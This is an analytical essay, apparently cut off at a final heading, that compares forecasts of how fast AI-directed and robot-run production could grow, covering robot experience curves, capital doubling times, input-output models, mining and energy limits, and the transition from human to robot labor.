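Many products follow an experience curve, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Todd uses 20%, the figure for solar power and about the middle of the 5–40% he found for other industries. At that rate, ten doublings cut the cost of a robot from $100,000 to about $10,000 (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). He adds that a humanoid uses only about a tenth as much material as a car, so the cost might eventually fall to $1,000, or $2,000 if precise motor control remains hard to manufacture. The curve alone gives a similar figure of about $2,500 after the 16.6 doublings that would take production to a billion a year.

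Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates for several sectors of how many times production must double for the cost to halve. The last column converts these estimates into Todd's terms.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
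| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| The whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data, and Davidson and Hadshar say they have no trustworthy data for robots. The rows for agriculture, chips and the whole economy measure something slightly different, cumulative research spending instead of units made. Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost of robots to halve with every one to five doublings. After ten doublings, a $100,000 robot would cost $25,000 at the slow end and about $100 at the fast end.

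### A head start or a steeper curve

All of these curves describe industries run by people. Kokotajlo argued in the online discussion of *The industrial explosion* that superintelligence would need fewer doublings to halve the cost, because it would learn faster and depend less on experiments and hands-on practice. Davidson suggested that it might instead learn, say, ten times as much from each robot made. The curve would then keep its slope, but the industry would be further along it. If robots reached a given level of efficiency after 100 billion units under human management, they would reach it after 10 billion under superintelligence.

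For example, suppose people have already built 100,000 robots, the latest ones cost $100,000 each, and the cost falls by 20% with each doubling of the total built. With the head start, each new robot counts as ten for the purpose of learning. With the steeper curve, the cost falls by 36% per doubling, as much as it would ordinarily fall over two doublings.

| Robots built in total | Cost under human management | Cost with a tenfold head start | Cost with a steeper curve |
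|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $48,000 | $23,000 | $23,000 |
| 100 million | $11,000 | $5,200 | $1,200 |
| 10 billion | $2,500 | $1,200 | $60 |

Who is right makes no practical difference for the first million robots. The gap becomes large only later, when the steeper curve gives absurdly low costs. At $60, an 80 kg robot would cost 75 cents per kilogram, which would barely pay for the materials. The curve would therefore have to flatten at some point, unless superintelligence found much cheaper materials and ways to process them.

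Kokotajlo tested Davidson's view with a thought experiment about ten-year-olds who run a robot company with their wealthy parents' money. If a difference in ability only shifts the curve, the children could match Tesla's robots in quality and price just by making ten times as many, which seems wrong. Davidson agreed that the children would probably get stuck early, perhaps without ever making a working robot. He suggested that people might also reach a plateau, while superintelligence continued along the same curve to a much higher plateau.

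Davidson objected to a permanently steeper curve because the advantage per robot would have to keep growing, from ten times as much learning to more than a thousand times, and he saw no reason why it should. Kokotajlo replied that the advantage grows this way whenever one side reaches a plateau and the other doesn't, and also when engineers succeed on the first attempt. Modern engineers can calculate how strong a rope bridge must be before they build it, whereas earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures to learn this. Davidson found this plausible. He thought better research methods could make superintelligence ten thousand times as good at learning from each unit, and that if the gain arrived gradually, it would look much like a steeper curve.

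I think Kokotajlo is right that ability can change more than the starting point, but the bridge example works because people already understood the physics. Some facts about a robot become clear only with use. If an elbow motor tends to fail after two years, superintelligence might predict this from the design or from accelerated tests, but it can't observe two years of ordinary wear in six months. Reaching a billion robots a year within a year would require committing to most of the designs before the first robots had years of use.

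### Comparing the forecasts

The times that apply Todd's factor of 2–10, and the human-run time for *AI 2027*, are calculated from the forecasters' numbers. The forecasters gave the other times themselves.

| Forecast | Starting point | Target | Time without AI direction | Time with AI direction | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, car plants converted | World car industry | 1 billion robots a year | Perhaps under 5 years | 0.5–2.5 years | Weight of cars, with a guess at the timing and the speed-up |
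| Todd, no conversion | 10,000 robots a year | 1 billion robots a year | 17 years | 1.7–8.5 years | One doubling a year, with a guess at the speed-up |
| Kokotajlo's comment | 10,000 robots a year | 1 billion robots a year | 5 years | About 1 year | Wartime aircraft, SpaceX and judgment |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Superintelligence in December 2027 | 1 million robots a month | About 5 years | About 1 year | Wartime mobilization, made about five times faster |
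| Cotra and Lee, Lee's view | A working prototype | A stock of 100 million or 1 billion robots | 10–20 years | Not estimated | Slow spread of earlier technologies, such as self-driving taxis |

Lee's forecast is slower than it looks, because his target is the number of robots in existence, which production of a billion a year would pass within a year. He also starts from a robot with all the abilities of a person, which he doesn't think anyone is close to building. Todd and Kokotajlo start from the far less capable humanoids that companies were already making.

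The estimates that roughly agree on a fivefold speed-up are not independent. Todd told Kokotajlo that a factor of about five sounded plausible, and both had drawn on Shulman. The online version of AI 2027 basically agrees with Forethought's account of the industrial explosion. Davidson and Hadshar's factor of 2 to 4 for AI-managed factories is also a judgment. Testing these estimates would require measuring how much time AI planning saves on the same kind of factory refit, including the wait for tools and parts.

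## How quickly could robots double once they do the work themselves?

The doubling time of the robot stock determines how long people keep doing most of the physical work. Suppose 8 million humanoids are working, slightly more than people would have built by the end of 2030 if human-managed production grew steadily to 10 million a year. A robot that runs around the clock works about four times the hours of a full-time employee, so these robots would replace 32 million people. Their number would have to double six times to match 2 billion manual workers. That would take 3 years if the stock doubles every six months, 6 years if it doubles every year, and 12 years if it doubles every two years. If AI direction doubled what each person produces, the robots would need only one more doubling to catch up.

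Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways, and Binder uses a third. All three methods hold physical technology at today's level, so they leave out experience curves, and they assume that owners reinvest everything the machines produce in more machines.

### How long a factory takes to produce its own value

Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on the simpler of their two methods, which compares the value of a factory's physical capital with the value the factory adds each year. If a $1 billion factory adds $1 billion a year, all of it as new equipment and buildings, its capital can double in a year. If it adds half as much, doubling takes two years. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. Dividing the capital by the value added gives a doubling time of about 2.1 years.

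The paper mistakenly gives both amounts in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio. Its summary table also inverts the formula, showing value added divided by capital. That gives 0.48, which is a growth rate of 48% a year rather than a doubling time. The formula for the paper's other method has the same mistake, but the calculations in the text divide in the correct order.

The two-year figure also assumes that the factories save up their output and double all at once. If each new machine goes to work as soon as it is finished, growth compounds, and the doubling time falls to ln 2 / 0.48, or 1.4 years. Wear slows this growth. American equipment loses roughly 10–20% of its value a year and buildings 2–4%, so a half-and-half mix might lose 9%. Growth would then be 39% a year and the doubling time 1.8 years, close to the original two.

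Davidson and Hadshar adjust for the time it takes to build complex factories, often more than a year, and for the cost of labor. Human labor makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, and robots would lower that labor cost but not remove it. Davidson and Hadshar think running the factories day and night would more than make up for both. They then apply their factor of two to four for AI management, which brings the doubling time to a year or less.

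The data support a doubling time of about two years, and only the management factor brings that down to one. A gain like the 17% at the Indian textile plants would shorten it only from 2.1 years to 1.8.

Another weakness is that manufacturing can't reproduce itself alone. Some of that $2.6 trillion is food and medicine, which can't be used to build factories. New factories also need electricity, ore and construction crews, so the industries that supply them have to grow too. Some of them need far more capital than manufacturing does. The American power system, for instance, has over $7 of capital for every dollar of electricity it sells in a year.

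### How long a robot takes to pay for itself

For their other estimate, Davidson and Hadshar imagine that humanoid robots drop from the sky, able to do any physical task a person can, with unlimited AI to control them. The calculation goes as follows:

1. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year.
2. The robot works three times as many hours and, under good AI control, is twice as productive as the average worker, so its work is worth $240,000 a year.
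3. A humanoid costs $30,000–150,000 to make. At $100,000, it earns back its cost in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar consider five months too short, mainly because today's price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. A factory might spread its construction cost over ten years of output. If the robot stock doubles every year, the first year's robots have to cover the whole construction cost, so that part of a robot's cost rises tenfold. With a two-year doubling time, it rises fivefold. Davidson and Hadshar think a robot's earnings could cover this, because it would earn six times as much in two years as in five months. The correct figure is 4.8 times. In the worst case, where factories and machines account for the entire cost of a robot, it would pay for itself in just over the two-year doubling time. If factories and machines accounted for 30%, it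 would take about 1.3 years.

The same problem comes up with computer chips. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman noted that the chipmaker TSMC had about $70 billion of revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To recover the full cost of its factories in a single year, it would have to charge well over twice as much. Shulman thinks buyers would pay, because a $30,000 chip that did the work of a $100-an-hour professional would earn back its price in 300 hours.

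Doubling faster also costs more money. A new factory takes one to two years to build, and Davidson and Hadshar say that doubling in five months would require building one in weeks, which they call a 50-fold speed-up. That seems too strict, because a factory that opened after two months would still have three months left to make robots. It would need a speed-up of only 6 to 12 times, though nobody has come close to that either. They judge that both penalties become small at a doubling time of about two years and settle on one to two years. They then halve this because as much as half the cost of making a robot today may be human cognitive labor that AI would do almost for free, which again gives about a year or less.

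A more serious problem is that this method values the robot's work at today's wages, which are high because workers are scarce. The thousandth robot in a factory with a hundred machines would have little to do. Binder's similar payback calculation, for a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor around the clock, gives six weeks, but his model of the whole economy gives a doubling time of about a year. Robots could pay for themselves quickly and still multiply slowly, because the machines they work with take much longer to reproduce.

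Davidson and Hadshar give inconsistent estimates of how quickly robots could double. The main text says that robots might double "on the order of a year" and the forum summary says "about once per year", but the appendix concludes that the first doublings will probably take "a few years". At three years per doubling, the robots in the opening example would need 18 years to match the human workforce, compared with 6 at one year per doubling. The longer estimate may be partly based on the nearby examples of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which all doubled about every two years when demand was high. But those products didn't build themselves, so their growth depended on how fast the rest of the economy could supply factories and workers.

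The world's robot stock took six years to double last time, but people still had to staff the factories, so that pace isn't strong evidence against a doubling time of one year. It does show that the one-year estimate goes far beyond anything robots have done so far.

### Counting what every industry needs

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, includes all the missing suppliers in his series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses input-output tables, in which a government records what each industry buys from every other. For example, the column for aluminum smelting lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminum. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would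 need in 1950. According to Binder, the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

From such tables one can calculate the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. The idea is easier to see with two industries. Imagine an economy with free robot labor that makes only machines and steel:

- Machine works hold $100 million of machines and produce $100 million of new machines a year, using up $50 million of steel.
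- Steel mills need $3 of machines for each dollar of yearly output, so making that steel takes another $150 million of machines.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year. With $250 million in use, $25 million of the new ones are replacements.

That leaves $75 million of additional machines, 30% of the stock. If the owners divide them between works and mills in the same 2:3 ratio, everything grows by 30% a year, and with continuous reinvestment the economy doubles every 2.3 years. Applying Davidson and Hadshar's ratio to the machine works alone would give faster growth, because it ignores the machines in the mills. The works add $50 million of value on $100 million of capital, which is 40% growth after wear.

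Growth depends heavily on the mix of machines. If the same economy started with $200 million of machines in the works and only $50 million in the mills, it would have enough steel for $33 million of new machines a year. Some of these would replace worn-out machines, so the stock would grow by about 3%. The Von Neumann rate therefore describes an economy that already has the right proportions, which today's economy does not.

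For the real economy, Binder solves the same problem with 398 industries at once:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists each industry's output. *A* contains the goods that industries use up, *D* the replacements for worn-out capital, and *B* the capital needed per dollar of yearly output. The unknowns are the growth rate *g* and the proportions in *x*. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one growth rate allows every industry's output to be positive, and that this rate is the maximum. Everything then grows at that rate, so *g* gives the doubling time of both the robot stock and output.

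The table shows Binder's results for 2017 American production methods. In the priced case, a $30,000 robot body replaces about four full-time workers, and a $425,000 share of a data center does the mental work of about 130 workers.

| How hard the equipment runs | Free labor | Priced robots and computing | Ten times those prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it does today | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
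| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Around the clock, with realistic downtime | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the year | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Replacing workers takes only a small share of output even in this fast-growing economy, with robot manufacturing at 1.4% and data centers at 0.5%. Construction makes up nearly a fifth of output, about four times its current share, and machinery makes up 17%, up from 1%. Most of the effort goes into ordinary heavy equipment used to make other heavy equipment.

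In his later summary, Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect the growth rate significantly, but his own table doesn't really support this, because the increase cuts growth by about 40%. The last column may be the most relevant for the early years. It assumes a robot costs $300,000 instead of $30,000, and Binder says humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands. Some models are much cheaper, such as Unitree's child-sized G1 at about $13,500, but a robot that could do a full range of factory work might well start out expensive. Two years is then a better guess than one for the first doubling, unless the factories run around the clock from the start.

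Binder expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between the last two rows, since robots can change tools and carry out maintenance faster than people, but a hot furnace still has to cool. The bottom row probably overstates what is possible, because the model appears to treat mine employees' average working week of 46 hours as the mines' operating hours. Most mines already run around the clock in shifts, so they have much less idle time to recover than this implies. The estimate based on today's operating hours avoids this problem and gives a doubling time of 1.1 to 2.1 years.

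Results for other countries are similar. Binder repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data and got an average of 1.3 years, with Germany slowest at 1.8. That average excludes Britain and Ireland, whose unusually fast results he attributes to faulty data. China, the most important country, is missing. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder said that he couldn't find reliable figures for it but would expect somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese production uses more labor and less capital.

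Binder and Forethought both estimate a doubling time of about a year. Davidson and Hadshar start from two years and halve it to account for better management. Binder's model includes no improvement in management and gets a shorter time mostly from detailed data on which industries the expansion needs, so the agreement between the two estimates shouldn't add much confidence in the management factor. Of the three methods, the input-output model deserves the most weight because it is the only one that includes the suppliers.

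### Mines and chips

Many readers of these estimates object that raw materials would run short first. Davidson and Hadshar reply that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes or got better at mining. That record comes from economies that grew by a few percent a year and had decades to adjust, so it is weak evidence about an economy that doubles every year. Forethought also argued that its capital ratio already covers the cost of resources, since a dollar of capital could produce the same value in mining as in manufacturing. But the ratio comes from manufacturing data, which leave out the capital used in mining.

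Binder's model includes mines, so he could test the objection. He raised the capital needed to extract each unit of raw material, as would happen when companies turn to poorer deposits, and recalculated the growth rate. The times below are converted from his growth rates for equipment that runs around the clock with realistic downtime. Without any increase in capital needs, the doubling time is 0.88 years.

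| Mining sector | Twice the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.88 years | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| Coal | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Oil and gas | 0.95 | 1.19 | 1.69 | 2.97 |
| All mining, including other minerals | 1.00 | 1.39 | 2.17 | 4.18 |

Metals would barely affect the doubling time, because mining is only about 1% of economic output. Copper is the most constraining of the bulk metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital means mining as much again as in all of history. The ore mined today is roughly 0.5% copper. Binder estimates that the grade would fall to about 0.37% for an economy twice the current size, raising the capital needed per ton by a factor of 1.4, and to 0.15% for one ten times the size, raising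 it by a factor of 3.3. Somewhere near 0.1%, most of the remaining copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminum could replace copper in most electrical uses before then, though motors and cables would be bulkier.

A shortage of rare earths may affect robots more than the average product. Strong motor magnets that have to withstand heat contain dysprosium, which occurs mixed with larger amounts of other rare earths that few people want. Binder estimates that producing dysprosium would take seven times as much capital per ton in an economy ten times the current size. Motors can use ferrite magnets instead, but these store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, which is a serious drawback in an arm that has to lift its own motors.

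Allowing for slow mine openings and poorer ore raises the estimated doubling time from 0.88 to about 0.94 years, although critics have argued that the time needed to open mines rules out yearly doubling by itself. If a new mine takes three years to open and the money is spent gradually, the average dollar is spent about a year and a half before the mine opens. The rest of the economy grows more than threefold in that time, so the delay can be treated as if each mine needed about three times as much capital. Combined with Binder's allowance for poorer ore, this raises the capital needed roughly tenfold for copper and fivefold for iron. The 0.94-year estimate comes from reading the losses for those multiples off the table and adding them together.

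But this calculation assumes that companies started building the mines on time. If the economy doubles every year, a mine that takes three years to build has to serve an economy eight times as large as when work began. Few mining companies would bet on such growth before the boom had started. A metal shortage is therefore a bigger threat to the first few doublings than to the long-run rate, and higher prices, scrap and substitutes would have to make up for the missing supply. Critics have also asked who would finance mines if the boom pushed up interest rates. Only mines whose output had become very expensive could compete for funding, which is one reason to expect metal prices to rise sharply early on.

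A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced computer chips were a more likely bottleneck than metals, because the chip industry is complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital the economy needs, and that chipmakers can compensate for long lead times by expanding more. He admitted that he hadn't investigated this in detail and that one of his larger sectors could hide a shortage. This is a fair criticism of the method in general, because an input-output table treats every dollar of electronics as much the same, whether it buys a simple sensor or a machine that only one company in the world can build.

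### Energy

Oil is the resource that would run short. Binder estimates that adding as much capital as the world has now would take 700–1,000 billion barrels, and only about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. An economy five times the current size couldn't run on oil with today's methods. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them would do enormous damage to the climate.

Switching to electricity slows growth because solar panels, batteries and reactors need more capital up front. At projected 2030 costs, the economy would double every 1.5 years with solar power and four hours of battery storage, or every 1.4 years with nuclear power, compared with 0.88 years on fossil fuels. At 2023 costs, the doubling time with solar and batteries would be 1.9 years. Even 1.9 years may be too short, since a commenter pointed out, and Binder agreed, that four hours of storage is far too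 little for a reliable supply. Binder has since described the doubling time with electricity as closer to two years than one.

Readers of Davidson and Hadshar's paper raised a related objection about solar panels, which take around a year to generate the energy used to make them. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains why this energy payback time limits growth. If all the power from a set of panels goes into building more panels, and the payback time is *T* years, the set can grow at a rate of at most 1/*T* a year. With a one-year payback, it would take at least ln 2 years, or about eight months, to double.

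So the objection doesn't rule out yearly doubling, but an economy that ran on such panels and doubled every year would spend 69% of its electricity on making new ones, leaving 31% for everything else. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the leading panels already pay back their energy in less than a year, and that thin-film panels in equatorial deserts need about two-thirds of a year. Those desert panels would use 46% of their output to double every year. He also warned that rapid expansion lengthens the payback time, because the energy spent on building a solar factory has to come out of its first year or so of panels instead of being spread, as usual, over five or ten years of production. Rapid expansion makes robots more expensive for the same reason.

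One reply in the discussion was that nothing in physics fixes the payback time at a year. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double in a couple of days on sunlight. Shulman makes a similar argument from biology and expects that future panels could let energy production double in about a month. Future technology may make this possible, but an economy would still have to build its first robots with the panels available now.

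### Changing the production methods

Binder considers his one-year figure conservative because factories designed for expensive human workers are poorly suited to robots. In Part 3 of the series, he lets production methods change, but only to techniques that already exist or that American industry used in the past. His central estimate for the doubling time then falls to between four and eight months.

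Binder is most confident about removing things that exist only for people, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Together with faster construction, this brings the doubling time to about nine and a half months. Older technology could shorten it further. The maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with machines. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more people but less equipment per ton, so it is the better investment if robots supply the labor cheaply. Binder's model selects among methods from five different years for 97 products. With old methods, no human facilities, better management and cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, the doubling time falls to between four and a half and five months.

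Better management contributes little to this. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of the productivity gap between average plants and the top tenth. For a typical manufacturing industry, that is a gain of roughly 12%, far below Davidson and Hadshar's factor of two to four. Binder's figure is based on a study of what makes some plants more productive than others, and it is much closer to the results from India.

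Other parts of the calculation are much less certain. Anthropic's model Claude estimated the limits on how cheaply each kind of equipment could be built. These estimates aren't based on measurements, and Binder warns that individual values are only ballpark figures. He also hasn't recalculated the effects of resource depletion for the new mix of methods.

Older, labor-intensive methods make sense only if robots are cheap. In Binder's central case, robots and computing replace a worker for about 8% of the current wage. At ten times that cost, the saving nearly disappears, and modern factories, with few workers and many machines, would again be close to the best choice. The four-to-eight-month estimate therefore fits an economy that already mass-produces inexpensive robots better than one still building its first few million.

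## How long would the economy take to shift from human to robot labor?

Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but too little machinery and raw metal to double within a year, even if capable robots appeared tomorrow. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) estimates how long the United States would take to shift toward the industries that rapid growth requires. It projects that energy production, which he considers the best single measure of the economy's size, would double about four years after full automation and again roughly two years later.

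### A robot sector that starts from nothing

Binder begins with a simple model. Investors set up an autonomous sector in which robots do all the work. Its capital *K* grows at a rate *g* because the sector reinvests everything it makes. It also receives a fraction *i* of the existing economy's yearly output *Y*:

d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *iY*

If the sector starts with no capital, the solution is

*K* = (*iY*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)

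Total output has doubled once the autonomous sector produces as much as the existing economy, which the model treats as constant. If each dollar of yearly output requires *v* dollars of capital, that happens when *K* = *vY*. Solving for the time gives

*T* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gv*/*i*)

For example, take *g* = 0.6 a year, close to the maximum growth rate with today's production methods, and *v* = 3, roughly the American ratio of capital to output. Binder sets *i* at 13%, the share of American output that now goes into structures, equipment and housing.

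1. *gv*/*i* is 0.6 × 3 / 0.13, or 13.8.
2. The natural logarithm of 14.8 is 2.7.
3. Dividing by 0.6 gives 4.5 years, in line with Binder's "about five".

Most of the growth comes late. The autonomous sector adds 6% to total output after one year, 17% after two, 36% after three and 72% after four. If the sector reinvested nothing, building the capital at the same 13% a year would take 23 years.

The table applies the formula to other growth rates and levels of investment, again with *v* = 3.

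| Growth rate *g* | Doubling time of the autonomous sector | Years to double total output, investing 13% | Investing 1% | Investing 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3 years | 6.9 | 15.0 | 22.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 years | 4.5 | 8.7 | 12.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 years | 2.8 | 4.9 | 6.8 |

The level of investment has surprisingly little effect on how long the shift takes. Cutting it from 13% to 0.1% makes the starting contribution 130 times smaller, but the sector makes up the difference in seven doublings, which take eight years at *g* = 0.6. Halving *g* lengthens every doubling, so it adds years at any level of investment.

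The values used for *i* and *v* both look doubtful. Much of today's 13% replaces worn-out buildings and equipment, so the existing economy would shrink if investors diverted all of it. Halving *i* raises the example's estimate from 4.5 years to 5.6. A *v* of 3 is too high for a sector that grows by 60% a year, because each dollar of its capital must produce at least 60 cents of new capital annually. *v* can therefore be at most 1.7, which would lower the original estimate to 3.6 years. Making both changes gives 4.7 years, close to the original 4.5.

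### Why electricity comes last

The simple model ignores what the existing economy produces, even though haircuts, for example, can't be turned into power plants. Binder therefore also models 71 American industries separately. An imaginary planner decides at each moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capital to build there. No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows, and people must still receive everything they consume today.

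The planner's ultimate goal has little effect on the best plan for the early years. According to the turnpike theorem in economics, the fastest way to have a large amount of almost any product in the distant future is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first, then switch to that product near the end. Similarly, a driver on a long trip takes the highway even when the destination is some distance from it.

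In the results, machinery and primary metals double within months, construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities are the slowest of the important industries. Machinery starts out very small compared with what rapid growth requires, so a modest share of national investment can double it. Utilities take longer because electricity is already a large industry and power plants and grids are expensive.

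Suppose machine makers account for 1% of national output and need $1 of capital per dollar of yearly sales. Doubling their capacity would cost 1% of a year's output. If utilities account for 2% and need $7 of capital per dollar of sales, doubling their capacity would cost 14%, slightly more than the United States now invests in physical capital each year. These shares are illustrative, but the $7 is close to the real figure for the American power industry.

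The next table shows how many years utilities take to reach each size. The last column gives the years implied by Binder's long-run growth rates, which are slightly lower than those from his more detailed data.

| Scenario | Twice today's output | 4 times | 8 times | Long-run doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor, today's operating hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Priced robots and computing, today's operating hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
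| Priced robots and computing, around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

The price of robots adds only about two months to the first doubling, while running equipment around the clock saves almost two years because existing plants have a lot of unused capacity. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* uses Federal Reserve data showing that American utilities run at 73% of capacity, so running them at full capacity would increase output by 37% without any new power plants.

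Tearing down unneeded buildings and machines for reuse hardly helps. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but most are in use, and much of the surplus is in things like housing and shops. Even with an unrealistically high recovery rate, reuse would make utilities double at most a few months sooner. Converting car plants could still increase robot production enormously, even though it wouldn't add any electricity.

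The planner represents the best possible coordination, so the results are closer to the fastest feasible transition than to a forecast. Real companies would have to notice the opportunity, raise money and guess what others would build. The model also assumes today's production methods, and a country that expanded on solar power instead of fossil fuels would take longer to double its electricity supply. However, Binder keeps net exports fixed, which rules out importing extra machine tools. A single country could probably go faster by importing them, although the world as a whole could not.

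### How many robots the model builds

If equipment runs around the clock and each robot costs $30,000, the number of robots grows from almost zero to more than 20 million in about four years and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year. It then doubles about once a year.

Binder compares this with Epoch AI's estimates of production by 2030, and the two are close. Epoch AI considers it plausible that people could be making 10 million humanoids a year three years after a surge in demand. If they did, and doubled production again in the fourth year, they would have built about 22 million in total. Over the first four years, an economy with fully capable robots would not build many more robots than human managers might. It would pull ahead later, when human-managed production would run short of factories and parts but the robot economy would also be expanding its power plants and steel mills.

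The model assumes that robots can replace all labor from the first day, but it starts with almost no robots. Each robot does the work of about four full-time employees, so 20 million robots could replace 80 million people, roughly half the American workforce. Before the fourth year, people would presumably still do much of the physical work, but the model leaves out what they do and how well anyone directs them.

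### Construction time and consumption

In the model so far, new capital starts producing as soon as someone pays for it. Binder next adds a construction lag, during which a project uses steel and concrete but produces nothing. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, waiting two years for a factory adds about 10% to its effective cost at an interest rate of 5%. In an economy that grows by 80% a year, the same materials could have more than doubled in that time.

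People will also want to consume some of the extra output. Binder tries several limits on saving (the share of output invested) and never lets consumption fall below today's level. Each cell below gives the years until utilities double, then the further years until they double again. All cases assume around-the-clock operation.

| Highest share of output saved | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
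|---|---|---|---|
| No effective limit | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

With a 50% saving rate and a half-year lag, utilities double after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. Saving more than about 70% doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make machines and buildings can't expand quickly enough to use the money.

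The half-year column roughly fits projects that take a year, because, as with mines, the average dollar is spent about halfway through the project. The one-year column fits projects that take two years, which is common for Western factories. Equipment is usually ready sooner than buildings, so Binder thinks an average lag of 0.3–0.5 years is realistic once robots can build around the clock.

The assumed operating hours are more optimistic. At today's hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with no lag and no rise in consumption. It would take a little over six years if a half-year lag and 50% saving added 1.9 years, as they do in the around-the-clock case. Binder didn't calculate this combination, but this rough estimate suggests that "about four years" requires robots or people to work nights and weekends from the beginning.

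Saving would also have to rise a lot. In the online discussion of his paper with Hadshar, Davidson said that their doubling times assume all output is reinvested, whereas people today consume about 80% and reinvest 20%. If that continued, he said, doublings would take five times as long, so a one-year doubling time would become five years. This is true if growth is proportional to reinvestment. Binder's industry model gives a milder slowdown. With no lag, 30% saving makes the second doubling take twice as long as it does with no limit on saving, rather than the 3.3 times as long expected if growth were proportional to reinvestment. At 20% saving, the first doubling takes just under six years.

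In his post, Binder treats 30% as roughly today's saving rate, but in his later essay he writes that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, which agrees with Davidson's 20%. The slower figure is therefore the better guide to what would happen if saving habits didn't change.

There are good reasons to expect investment rates to rise. Davidson and Hadshar see the need for human operators as one limit on growth today, and investing in new factories should pay much better once they can run without them. Rivalry would also encourage investment. If two equal economies could both grow by 80% a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large after two years.

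A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* doubted that anyone would want so many goods, such as a new car every other day. Another replied that governments could put unlimited output into an arms race. That could create the demand, but very high saving would then depend as much on politics as on returns to investment. Without an arms race, people might well prefer to consume more, and growth would be slower. Even so, Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would eventually double every 20 months, as would the goods available to consumers.

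Slow adoption could matter more than Binder suggests. He calls a few years of adoption a rounding error compared with the uncertainty about whether AI this capable arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting the calendar date of the boom, but a three-year delay before companies start investing would nearly double the length of a four-year transition. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, argued more broadly that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

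### What AI-directed workers could add

Binder's model doesn't include a period in which AI directs human workers while robots are still scarce. Binder does expect the boom to draw more people into factories at first, because higher prices would make idle plants worth reopening. AI could shorten the transition by directing these workers better.

AI direction of human labor could give the robot economy more capacity to start from. In the simple model, if AI direction raises the existing economy's output by 50% and all of the gain goes to the autonomous sector, investment rises from 13% of the original output to 63%. The time until the sector matches the old economy then falls from 4.5 years to a little over two. But the gain would have to consist of machine tools, steel and power equipment. More restaurant meals, for example, would do little for robot factories. Binder also expects the economy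 to have shifted toward automation and capital goods before full automation arrives, which would shorten the transition, but he leaves this out because its size is so uncertain.

People could also run existing equipment around the clock, which cuts the time to the first doubling from 4.3 years to 2.4. Night shifts don't require robots, but they do require many more workers, including former office workers whom AI could train on the job. The model probably overstates the benefit, because mines have fewer idle hours than it assumes.

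Cutting the average construction lag from one year to half a year would also bring the first doubling forward from 5.8 years to 4.3, assuming 50% saving. Better planning could achieve part of this reduction, and robots would be needed only to build faster than human crews can.

These savings overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. Opening a factory six months early saves less time if the factory then has to wait for electricity. Because electricity supply is slow to expand, AI-directed workers would probably shorten the transition more by building power plants before the robots are ready than by assembling a few million extra robots.

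### If some tasks still need people

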